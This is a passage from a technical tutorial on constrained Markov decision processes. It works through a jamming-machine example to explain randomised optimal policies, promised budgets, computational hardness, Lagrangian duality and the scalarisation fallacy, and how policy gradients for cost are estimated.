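The shape of the set of achievable occupancy measures explains why this happens with a cost limit and not without one. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) describes this set as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic stationary policies. A linear quantity always reaches its maximum over a polytope at some corner, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners that don't correspond to any deterministic policy. The machine's polytope is a line segment from "always slow"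 to "always fast". The limit cuts it at a cost of 2, and the best remaining point is at the cut.

With M cost limits, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most M states. At a corner of a linear program, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, which here is one per state plus one per cost limit. Every visited state needs a non-zero unknown for at least one action, so M limits allow at most M extra actions. Feinberg and Shwartz proved this bound in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* for models that can have infinitely many states. For example, a robot with a thousand states and two cost limits never needs to randomise in more than two states.

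The operator can also toss the coin just once, before the run begins. Denardo and colleagues show that with K limits, an optimal policy can be a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies, ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. For the machine, the mixture runs fast throughout with probability 0.644 and slow throughout otherwise. This probability is higher than 5/9 because a machine that always runs fast spends less time in S. Their formula divides the required share of fast steps, 0.444, by the share of time that "always fast" spends in S, 0.690. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) proves a similar result without discounting, for runs that can end in a cost-free final state and for policies that may never reach it.

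The mixture meets the limit only on average over the coin toss. About 36 per cent of runs have no jams, while the rest have an expected cost of 3.10. If an engineer deploys one machine and tosses the coin once, that machine will probably exceed the limit on average for as long as it runs.

Feinberg and Shwartz describe another kind of optimal policy, which randomises only during an initial period and then follows a deterministic stationary rule. For example, the operator can run slow for four steps, run fast on the fifth with probability 0.82, and always run fast after that. J_C is exactly 2 because discounting reduces how much the later jams add to it. If discounting restarted after the fifth step, the expected cost for a machine in S would be 3.10.

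### Why the ordinary Bellman optimality equation fails

Without a cost limit, the best policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation

V(s) = max_a E[ r + γV(s′) ]

and taking the best action in each state gives a policy that is optimal from every start. The equation works because the best way to continue from s′ does not depend on how the process got there, or on what would have happened in some other state.

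With a cost limit, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. If the machine starts jammed, in H, with the same d = 2, the first jam uses one unit of the limit. That leaves (2 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for the cost from S onwards, and solving 4.5p/(1 + 0.45p) = 1.11 gives p = 5/18. So the best probability of running fast in S is 5/9 if the machine starts in S and 5/18 if it starts in H, even though S offers the same actions in both cases. An equation that assigns S one value and one best choice cannot give both probabilities.

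Applying the Bellman equation to the reward alone gives "always fast", which is infeasible. Greedy improvement also fails if it starts from the optimal constrained policy, which has p = 5/9. A slow step followed by that policy has value 1 + 0.9 × 12.44 = 12.2, and a fast step has value 12.64, so greedy improvement would always choose fast and break the limit. Yu and colleagues note that with average rewards, too, an optimal constrained policy need not be greedy with respect to its own reward values, so the usual optimality arguments do not carry over directly.

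Another idea is to require an expected future cost of at most 2 in every state. That rules out p = 5/9, because V_C(H) would be 2.8. The largest p that meets the requirement is 5/18, which earns only 11.36 from S. The original limit allows an expected cost of 2.8 after a jam because jams are uncertain when the run starts. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a 50/50 gamble with a cost of C if lost, which adds C/2 to the expected cost whether or not the player loses. The cost allowed after a jam therefore depends on the cost the policy would have incurred without one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* describes this as a cyclic dependency, which prevents a single backward pass from solving the problem.

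### Restoring dynamic programming with a promised budget

We can break the cycle by adding a number b to the state, which promises that the expected discounted cost from now on will be at most b. At each step the policy chooses how to act and what to promise in each possible next state. The new promises must keep the old one:

E[ c + γ b_{s′} ] ≤ b

The best reward W(s, b) that a policy can earn while keeping its promise then satisfies a Bellman optimality equation:

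W(s, b) = max E[ r + γW(s′, b_{s′}) ]

where the maximum is over the action probabilities and all the promises that satisfy the inequality. A promise below the smallest possible future cost is impossible to keep, so its value is −∞.

The machine starts in S with a promise of 2. At p = 5/9 it stays in S with probability 13/18 and jams with probability 5/18. It can keep the promise by promising 2 on staying in S and 2.8 on entering H, because

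0.9 × (13/18 × 2 + 5/18 × 2.8) = 2.

In H, the jam costs 1 and the machine returns to S with a promise of 2, since 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The promise in S never changes, which is why a stationary policy can be optimal. If the machine starts in H instead, the promise is 2 in H and 1.11 in S, and the same equation gives p = 5/18. The two answers for S no longer conflict because they are for different promises.

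For the machine, W(S, b) is 10 + (11/9) b for promises up to 3.10, and a larger budget adds no value. The operator has more than one best choice at b = 2. Running slow incurs no cost, so it allows a promise of 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 at the next step, and this is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 + 11/9 × 2.22) = 12.44, as before. An operator who keeps track of the promise doesn't need to randomise. Four slow steps raise the promise to 3.05, and the operator can then run fast and promise 2.98 in S and 3.79 in H. Some such deterministic choice always exists for this machine, so a deterministic policy with memory can earn the full 112/9. Memory can't always replace randomisation, though. In Szepesvári's left-right example, γ is 0, so only the first action counts and the policy has no history to use when choosing it.

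In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), McMahan calls such promises artificial budgets and uses them to turn a limit on a whole run into a restriction on each step. In his earlier paper, the policy instead promises a minimum reward in each next state and minimises the cost. Research on dynamic programming for constrained problems predates both papers and includes Piunovskiy's *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006).

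Kurečka and colleagues compute W for all promises at once by keeping, for each state, the whole frontier of achievable pairs of cost and reward. The machine's frontier from S is the segment from (0, 10) to (3.10, 13.79). A Bellman equation for sets builds each state's frontier from those of the next states. The researchers estimate the frontiers with Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating a branching tree of possible futures. After each real step, their planner, T-UCT, replaces the threshold with the promise for the state it reached.

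The experiments compared T-UCT with two earlier planners, CC-POMCP and RAMCP, on grid mazes and on a model of midtown Manhattan in which a vehicle accepts maintenance requests and incurs a cost when it is late. In Manhattan, T-UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74 per cent of the 600 configurations, and in all of them a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the true cost was more than 0.05 above the limit. CC-POMCP, which adds a penalty for cost to its objective, met the limit more often but collected as little as a tenth of T-UCT's reward because it refused almost every request. RAMCP often broke the rule for new promises, so its budget grew too large and it effectively ignored the limit. The rule is therefore important in practice, but T-UCT's guarantee holds only as the number of simulations per decision grows.

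Other methods keep a running account of the cost instead of adding a promise. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state, subtracting each cost as it occurs and dividing by γ at every step. Starting from 2 in S, the remaining budget would be 2.22 after the first step whether or not the machine had jammed. The promises have the same average, but allow 2.8 after a jam and 2 otherwise. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) also tracks the remaining budget, for problems where the transition probabilities are uncertain. It shows that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, the step number and the remaining budget.

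Yu and colleagues learn without knowing the transition probabilities by tracking the constraint violation so far, z. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever z rises and add it back when z falls. The penalty function is zero for negative z, then curves upwards, and finally becomes linear, which keeps the penalty for any one step bounded. Over T steps, the penalties add up to the penalty function at the final z, so the learner can treat the problem as an ordinary MDP with states (s, z). The shortfall in total reward and the total violation both grow roughly as √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms with this rate needed stronger assumptions or had no efficient implementation. But the number of arithmetic operations in Yu and colleagues' algorithm grows as T^2.5, so a million steps would need on the order of 10¹⁵ operations even for a small model.

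### How hard are constrained problems to solve?

Solving the linear program gives the best stationary policy in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds for any number of expected-cost limits, as long as they share one discount factor. In 2020, Szepesvári listed as an open question whether there is a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how large or precise the model's numbers are.

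The problem becomes much harder if the policy must be deterministic. Szepesvári mentions accountability and reproducibility as good reasons to want a deterministic policy, and McMahan's earlier paper gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one limit, so computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to solve every case in polynomial time. Finding a feasible deterministic policy is easy with one limit on expected cost, because we can solve an ordinary MDP that minimises the cost, but it is NP-hard with two limits.

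Szepesvári proves the result for two limits with a puzzle about routes. The Hamiltonian cycle problem asks whether a traveller can visit every city on a map exactly once and return to the start, using only the roads provided. Make each city a state and each road an action, and pay 1 whenever the traveller leaves the home city. A deterministic stationary policy then follows a fixed route. If it returns home every m steps, the total is

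1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

With five cities and γ = 1/2, a full tour has a total of 32/31 ≈ 1.032, whereas a loop through three cities has 8/7 ≈ 1.143. Two limits, one lower and one upper, require the total to be exactly 32/31. A deterministic policy that meets both is a full tour, so a fast way to check feasibility would also be a fast way to decide whether a full tour exists, which is a standard NP-complete problem. A randomised policy can reach the same total by mixing shorter and longer routes, so finding one does not require finding a full tour.

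This difficulty remains with promised budgets, because a deterministic policy has to choose a separate promise for every possible next state, and all the promises must fit into the current one. McMahan shows that even a single Bellman update is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. His algorithm chooses the promises one next state at a time and rounds the running total of cost up to a multiple of a small unit. Rounding leaves far fewer totals to consider, but the algorithm must then allow costs slightly above the budget.

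McMahan's earlier paper gave a method for a single limit on expected cost. The method always respects the limit and comes as close as desired to the best reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but it cannot handle several limits. His 2025 algorithm handles any fixed number of limits, including limits on the probability of a costly run. It finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one, and each cost exceeds its limit by at most a chosen amount ε. He also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can offer a better type of guarantee unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. An engineer with a strict limit of 2 could set the algorithm's limit to 1.95 and ε to 0.05. The resulting policy would respect the strict limit, provided that some deterministic policy costs no more than 1.95.

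The linear program no longer applies when the reward and costs have different discount factors, even if the policy may randomise. Each factor has its own occupancy measure, and all of these measures must come from the same policy. For a stationary policy, this means the ratios ν(s, a)/ν(s) must be the same for every measure, which is not a linear condition. Szepesvári reports a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 limits that all have distinct discount factors. The theorem needs almost twice as many limits as states, so it does not settle how hard the problem is with a single cost discounted at a different rate from the reward.

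## What does a Lagrange multiplier do to the cost limit?

The Bellman optimality equation fails for a CMDP because the limit links the states. A Lagrange multiplier removes this link by replacing the limit with a price. The multiplier λ is a number, zero or above, that gives the amount of reward charged for each unit of cumulative cost. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

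The Lagrangian subtracts the multiplier λ from a policy's return for every unit of cost above the limit and adds λ for every unit below it.

### An ordinary MDP for every price

J_R and J_C are discounted sums over the same runs, so J_R − λJ_C is the expected discounted sum of r − λc. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy. For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian therefore means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and the Bellman optimality equation applies again:

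V(s) = max_a E[ r − λc + γV(s′) ]

In the machine, a jam now has a reward of −λ. If λ = 1 and the operator always runs slow, V(S) is 10 and V(H) is −1 + 9 = 8. Running fast for one step and slow afterwards gives 2 + 0.9 × (10 + 8)/2 = 10.1, which is more than 10, so the best policy always runs fast. At λ = 1.5, V(H) falls to 7.5 and the fast step gives 9.875, which is less than 10, so the best policy always runs slow.

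### The dual function

The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given price:

D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ)

A feasible policy has J_C ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy, whatever λ is. For the machine, the best score on r − λc is either 10, from always running slow, or 13.79 − 3.10λ, from always running fast. Adding λd gives

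D(λ) = max(10, 13.79 − 3.10λ) + 2λ.

| λ | Best policy on r − λc | Its J_C | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 3.10 | 13.79 |
| 1 | always fast | 3.10 | 12.69 |
| 11/9 | every policy | 0 to 3.10 | 12.44 |
| 1.5 | always slow | 0 | 13.00 |
| 2 | always slow | 0 | 14.00 |

These bounds are useful even when λ is not the best choice. At λ = 1, the bound is 12.69, so the coin-tossing policy, with a reward of 12.24, is within 0.45 of the optimum.

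The dual problem is to find the multiplier, λ*, that gives the lowest bound. For the machine, λ* is 11/9 and the bound is 10 + 22/9 ≈ 12.44, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. This equality is called strong duality, and the difference between the two values, here zero, is the duality gap.

The dual problem is also easier to search than the original one. For each policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_C. D is the highest of these lines at each λ, so it is convex and any local minimum is a global minimum. The dual problem has only one variable per cost limit, even if the policy is a neural network with thousands of parameters. But evaluating D at each λ still requires solving an MDP.

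### Why the duality gap is zero

Every linear program has a dual program with one unknown for each constraint of the original. In the CMDP's linear program, each flow equation gives an unknown V(s) and the cost limit gives λ. Apart from a factor of 1 − γ, the dual program is

minimise Σ_s μ(s) V(s) + λd
subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for all s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

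For a fixed λ, the smallest V that satisfies these inequalities solves the Bellman optimality equation for r − λc, so the quantity being minimised is D(λ). A linear program with an optimal solution has the same optimal value as its dual, so strong duality holds for any feasible CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Altman showed that the duality gap is also zero for countably many states, under suitable conditions.

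Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the result for continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The standard theorem of convex optimisation does not apply directly, because J_R and J_C are not concave functions of the policy. Their proof instead shows that the best reward is a concave function of the threshold. For any two thresholds d₁ and d₂, some policy has an occupancy measure equal to the average of those of the two best policies. This policy earns the average of their rewards at a cost of at most (d₁ + d₂)/2, so the best reward at that midpoint is at least the average. Together with bounded rewards and Slater's condition, this concavity implies a zero gap.

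The proof needs one set of transition probabilities for both reward and cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

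### How large the multiplier can be

Slater's condition requires some policy to be strictly under the limit. Let π₀ be such a policy, with slack φ = d − J_C(π₀) > 0. With a zero gap, the best feasible reward J_R* equals D(λ*), which is at least the Lagrangian of π₀:

J_R* ≥ J_R(π₀) + λ*φ, so λ* ≤ (J_R* − J_R(π₀)) / φ.

For the machine, always running slow leaves a slack of 2, so the bound is 2.44/2 ≈ 11/9, which equals λ*. J_R* is usually unknown, but any upper bound on it can be used instead. The machine's reward is at most 2 per step, so J_R* is at most 20 and λ* is at most (20 − 10)/2 = 5. An algorithm can then search only values of λ from 0 to 5. The proof in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a bound of this kind, 2/φ on the sum of the multipliers.

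The bound becomes useless as the slack approaches zero. If the machine's threshold were 0, no policy could have a cost strictly below it. The duality gap would still be zero, but every λ from 11/9 upwards would minimise the dual function, so the multiplier could grow without limit.

### Restricted classes of policies

The zero gap depends on the operator being free to choose any policy. If the operator may use only the two deterministic policies, the dual function does not change, because one of them already maximizes the Lagrangian at every λ. The dual function's minimum is still 12.44, but the best feasible reward is now 10, so the gap is 2.44.

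Paternain and colleagues show that a rich enough class loses very little. Suppose that for any policy, the class contains another whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. The minimum of the dual function over the class is then at most J_R* and at least

J_R* − (B_r + λB_c) ε / (1 − γ)

where B_r and B_c bound the size of one step's reward and cost, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. For the machine with ε = 0.01, the loss is at most (2 + 1.22) × 0.01/0.1 ≈ 0.32. With γ = 0.99 and the same multiplier, it would be ten times as large.

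They tested this in a grid world where an agent can reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly for each value of the multiplier, the gap was almost zero. It grew as they made larger blocks of neighbouring cells share one rule, and with the coarsest grid the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also caution that most neural-network policies output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. Such a policy could not, for instance, swerve left or right around an obstacle with equal probability and never drive straight into it.

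### The multiplier as a price

The optimal multiplier measures how much more reward a slightly looser limit would allow. The machine's best reward is 10 + (11/9)d for limits d up to 3.10, so raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 adds about 0.12.

We can also find this multiplier from a single decision. A fast step earns 1 more than a slow step. With probability 0.5 it also causes a jam, which takes up the next step and loses the reward of 1 that a slow step would have earned. After discounting, the expected loss is 0.45. The operator therefore gains a net 0.55 in reward for 0.45 units of cost, or 11/9 per unit.

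The multiplier λ* is the rate at which the best reward rises with the limit d, and it holds only for small changes in d. Using it to predict the effect of raising d from 2 to 4 gives a reward of 14.89, but no policy earns more than 13.79. Once d exceeds 3.10, even always running fast meets the limit, so raising d further does not increase the reward and λ* is 0. In larger models, λ* typically falls in several steps as d increases, since the best reward is a concave function of d.

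### The tie at λ*

For the machine, solving the ordinary MDP with reward r − λ*c does not reliably give an optimal policy within the cost limit, even when λ* is known. Every policy has J_R = 10 + (11/9)J_C, so at λ* = 11/9 every policy scores exactly 10. An MDP solver could return "always fast", which breaks the limit, or "always slow", which leaves some of the allowed cost unused. Changing λ slightly does not help, because the only best policy is "always fast" at λ = 1.22 and "always slow" at λ = 1.23.

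In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls this mistake the scalarisation fallacy. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP, the penalised problem must have solutions other than the one we want. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, all of Alice's strategies have the same expected winnings, but only the equal mix is safe if Bob can change his strategy. Likewise, p = 5/9 is the machine's only policy with a Lagrangian that stays at 12.44 for every λ. An opponent who could choose λ would set it to 0 against "always slow", reducing the Lagrangian to 10, and raise it without limit against "always fast".

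The tie can extend beyond two actions in a single state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal for the constrained problem. But if the multipliers for both regions are below 1, the optimal policy for the penalised problem visits the base as often as possible, which is half the time. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every location gives the same reward and all policies tie.

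The four researchers also wrote the 2019 paper on zero duality gaps, and their later result limits what that paper implies in practice. A zero gap gives the best achievable reward, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it. They prove that the optimal policies of a CMDP are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian at λ*. To identify them, we must also require that the policy is feasible and that its cost equals the limit whenever λ* is above 0. For the machine, setting J_C = 2 then gives p = 5/9. They propose adjusting the multipliers continually while the agent runs, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time.

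### Can one reward function always suffice?

Szepesvári uses the tie to argue against Sutton's reward hypothesis. The argument applies to any reward function on the same states and actions, not just r − λc. If running fast with probability 5/9 maximises some reward, then slow and fast must be equally good in S, so both deterministic policies are also optimal. No reward function can therefore make the constrained optimum the only optimal policy.

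In reply, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, and proves that a reward function can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how delay affects preferences. CMDPs can violate two of the four, independence and continuity, so they fall outside this definition of a goal.

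Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. They give a small example of a CMDP that violates this, and the machine does too. "Always slow" ranks above "always fast", which is infeasible. A fair coin toss between "always slow" and itself still gives a reward of 10. A fair toss between "always fast" and "always slow" has an average cost of 1.55 and an average reward of 11.90, so it is feasible and ranks higher. Continuity requires a break-even point between better and worse options, but mixing p = 5/9 with even a tiny chance of "always fast" exceeds the cost limit, so the ranking drops abruptly.

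The reply is strongest when the limit stands in for harm. If each jam does damage worth 11/9 units of reward, all the machine's policies really are equally good and the tie does not matter. The reply is less convincing if a contract or regulation limits the average itself. Two plants that share a quota of jams may reasonably run one machine fast and the other slow, even though running both fast would exceed the quota. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also questions whether goals must satisfy the axioms. It objects that the axioms exclude incomparable values and some attitudes to risk, and it recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

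### Breaking the tie with entropy

Entropy regularisation gives the penalised problem a unique best policy for each λ. It adds a bonus at each step of τ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how random the choice is. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this uniqueness, which makes the dual function smooth, with a slope equal to the best policy's slack, d − J_C. If the dual function's minimum is at a positive λ, the slope there is zero, so the policy's cost J_C equals the limit d.

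With τ = 0.1, the machine's optimal multiplier falls to about 1.09, and the only optimal policy has p = 5/9. Small errors in the multiplier now have small effects: at λ = 1.10, p is 0.548 and J_C is 1.98. But the engineer must solve for the multiplier again after adding the bonus. At the old value of 11/9, the optimal policy has p ≈ 0.44 and J_C ≈ 1.64, which leaves part of the limit unused.

In models with more states, the bonus also moves the policy away from the original optimum. A smaller τ reduces this distortion but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in λ. Entropy regularisation also does not make the reward hypothesis hold in its original form, because the bonus depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on the state and action.

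### Choosing the penalty by hand

An engineer who subtracts w times the cost from the reward is maximising the Lagrangian at λ = w. Unlike a solved multiplier, w stays the same when the machine changes. Suppose w = 4 and the machine always runs slow. New parts then reduce the chance that a fast step causes a jam from 0.5 to 0.25. Always running fast now has a cost of 1.84, which meets the limit of 2, and earns 16.33. λ* drops to 0, but with w = 4 the best policy is still to always run slow, which earns 10.

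Finding weights by trial and error also takes many more training runs when there are several limits. With five costs and ten candidate weights for each, testing every combination takes 100,000 runs. The dual function is jointly convex in the five multipliers, so they can be optimized together instead.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares learned and fixed multipliers for a controller that must follow demand while keeping temperatures within safe ranges. The learned multiplier led to the fewest and smallest violations. Fixed values of 0.4 and 0.5, which were close to the learned values, also improved safety considerably. In this application, much of the benefit of learning the multiplier came from finding a suitable value without a manual search.

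*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, but acknowledges that penalties work with standard training methods and often give an adequate baseline. Penalties also suit preferences that have no clear threshold. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and with either approach, meeting a limit on the training data does not guarantee meeting it on new data. The paper objects to treating a non-negotiable requirement as a trade-off because penalties are convenient.

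## How is the gradient of a cumulative cost estimated?

For a fixed multiplier λ, a learner can raise the Lagrangian by adjusting the policy's parameters in small steps. It chooses the direction using the gradients of J_R and J_C, which give the rate at which each quantity changes with each parameter. Policy-gradient methods estimate the whole gradient at once from runs of the current policy. One could instead change one parameter, run the policy again and compare the average costs, but that takes too long for a neural network with thousands of parameters, and it is noisy even for the machine. Raising p from 0.55 to 0.56 raises J_C by 0.029, but the difference between two averages of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.094.

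### The policy gradient theorem for a cost

Let ∇ stand for the derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. V_C(s) is the average of Q_C(s, a) over the policy's actions, so the product rule gives

∇V_C(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q_C(s, a) + Σ_a π(a | s) ∇Q_C(s, a).

Q_C(s, a) is the immediate cost plus γ times the expected V_C at the next state. The immediate cost and the transition probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so ∇Q_C(s, a) is just γ times the expected ∇V_C(s′). If h(s) stands for the first sum, then

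∇V_C(s) = h(s) + γ E[ ∇V_C(s′) ].

This is a Bellman equation with h in place of the cost. Its solution is the expected discounted sum of h along a run, so ∇J_C is h(s) times the discounted visits to s, added up over all states. We can also write ∇π as π ∇log π, which turns h(s) into an average over the policy's own actions:

∇J_C = (1/(1 − γ)) E[ ∇log π(a | s) Q_C(s, a) ]

Here the states and actions follow the discounted occupancy measure ν. Sutton and colleagues published this result for rewards in 1999 as the policy gradient theorem, and the proof is the same for a cost.

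Changing the policy also changes how often the process visits each state, but the gradient does not require the derivative of ν. Q_C already includes every later cost of an action, so it covers the effect of reaching different states. A learner therefore only has to observe transitions, without knowing the transition probabilities or their derivatives.

For the machine at p = 5/9, increasing p moves probability from slow to fast, so h(S) = 2.16 − 1.8 = 0.36. There is no choice in H, so h(H) is 0. With 8 discounted visits to S,

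dJ_C/dp = 8 × 0.36 = 2.88.

Differentiating the closed formula J_C = 4.5p/(1 + 0.45p) gives 4.5/(1 + 0.45p)², which is also 2.88. The reward values of the two actions are 12.64 and 12.2, so dJ_R/dp = 8 × 0.44 = 3.52. The ratio 3.52/2.88 is 11/9, which is λ*.

### Subtracting a baseline

The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0. We can therefore subtract a baseline b(s) from Q_C(s, a) without changing h(s), provided that b does not depend on the action. The usual baseline is V_C(s), which replaces Q_C with the cost advantage A_C.

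Subtracting a baseline leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged but greatly reduces its standard deviation. The derivative of log π with respect to p is 1/p = 1.8 for a fast step and −1/(1 − p) = −2.25 for a slow one. Without a baseline, a fast step in S contributes 1.8 × 2.16 = 3.89 and a slow step contributes −2.25 × 1.8 = −4.05, so the average is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 3.94. With the advantages 0.16 and −0.2, the contributions are 0.29 and 0.45. The average is still 0.36, but the standard deviation is 0.08.

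### From whole-run costs to generalised advantage estimation

In practice the learner does not know Q_C and must replace it with a quantity calculated from recorded runs. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists the main options when the signal is a reward, and they work equally well for costs.

The crudest estimator multiplies the sum of ∇log π(a | s) over all the steps of a run by the run's total discounted cost. This estimate is correct on average, but each action gets credit or blame for earlier costs, which it cannot have caused. The contribution of these earlier costs averages to zero but adds a lot of noise.

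The reward-to-go estimator leaves out costs incurred before step t. It multiplies ∇log π at step t by the cost from step t onwards, discounted back to step t, and by γᵗ to discount back to the start of the run. Subtracting a critic's estimate of V_C(s_t) from the cost from step t onwards removes most of the noise caused by the general level of the cost.

The remaining noise comes from random events long after the action. A critic can replace these too. The simplest way is to use the TD error, δ_t = c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), which looks one step ahead and leaves the rest to the critic. Adding the discounted TD errors of k successive steps gives an estimate that uses k recorded costs before it relies on the critic. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average over every k, and the sum simplifies to

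Â_t = δ_t + γκ δ_{t+1} + (γκ)² δ_{t+2} + …

where κ is a number from 0 to 1. Most papers call it λ, the same letter as the multiplier. At κ = 0 only the first TD error remains, and at κ = 1 the sum equals the recorded cost-to-go minus the critic's value.

For the machine, we can calculate how noisy each estimate of dJ_C/dp is when the critic is exact:

| Estimator | Standard deviation per run | Runs for a standard error of 10 per cent |
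|---|---|---|
| Whole-run cost, runs of 100 steps | 37 | 17,000 |
| Cost-to-go | 8.3 | 830 |
| Cost-to-go minus V_C | 2.6 | 80 |
| GAE, κ = 0.95 | 2.1 | 54 |
| GAE, κ = 0 | 0.86 | 9 |

The whole-run figure gets worse as runs get longer, because every extra step adds noise.

An exact critic makes κ = 0 look like the best choice, but a wrong critic biases the gradient. Suppose the critic values both states at 2, although the true value of H is 2.8. With κ = 0, a jam then produces the same TD error as staying in S, so running fast appears to add no cost at all:

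| κ | Average estimate of dJ_C/dp (true value 2.88) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 |
| 0.95 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 2.88 |

At κ = 1 the estimate is unbiased whatever the critic's values are, because the critic then serves only as a baseline. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance. More runs reduce variance, but a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. A cost critic that underestimates the cost of dangerous states is a particular problem, because its error makes the policy less careful.

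### Does the cost critic earn its keep?

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared Monte Carlo estimates, which use no critic, with GAE at κ = 0.95. Their algorithm is a trust-region method for problems where no cost is acceptable. A setting called the safety bias determines the share of the largest available cost reduction that each update must achieve. They trained simulated robots for 20 million steps with five random seeds, and measured the share of episodes without cost and the "safe reward", which is the average reward when episodes with a cost count as zero.

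| Task | Monte Carlo, bias 0.75 | GAE, bias 0.75 | GAE, bias 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66% safe) | 5.9 (40%) | 2.3 (62%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | 5.0 (51%) | 1.7 (69%) |
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 10.2 (96%) | 8 (99%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (98%) | 0.67 (100%) | 18 (98%) |

At the same safety bias, GAE earned more reward than Monte Carlo on the first three tasks but was less safe. Raising the bias to 0.8 brought GAE close to the Monte Carlo results, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that the two estimators offer similar trade-offs. Swimmer Velocity does not fit this pattern well, because Monte Carlo earned far more reward there. However, the results varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 35 around a mean of 18) that the difference may be due to chance.

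The clearest difference was in computing time. On Point Goal, the updates for each batch took 31 times as long with GAE (8.12 against 0.26), mostly because of the critics. Each batch contained 20,000 steps, which may be enough to make the noise of Monte Carlo estimates tolerable. A robot that can collect only a few hundred steps between updates would probably need a critic more.

### From sampled runs to an update

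An actor-critic method for a CMDP repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy N times and record every state, action, reward and cost.
2. Calculate the TD errors for reward and for cost, using one critic for each, and combine them into advantages Â_R and Â_C.
3. Add up γᵗ ∇log π(a_t | s_t) Â_R over all the steps, and divide by N to get g_R. Do the same with Â_C to get g_C.
4. Average the discounted costs of the runs to get an estimate of J_C, and subtract d.
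5. Move the policy's parameters a small distance in the direction g_R − λg_C, and adjust λ according to J_C − d.
6. Update both critics with the new data.

With separate critics for the reward r and the cost c, the learner subtracts λ times the cost gradient from the reward gradient, so a new λ changes only this subtraction. The learner could instead train a single critic on r − λc, since the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, but that critic would be out of date every time λ changed.

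For the machine at p = 5/9, the combined gradient is 3.52 − 2.88λ. At λ = 1 it is +0.64, so the operator should run fast more often. At λ = 1.5 it is −0.80.

At λ = 11/9, all the machine's policies tie, so the combined gradient is zero for every p, and only J_C − d distinguishes feasible values of p from infeasible ones.

### Why J_C − d needs its own estimate

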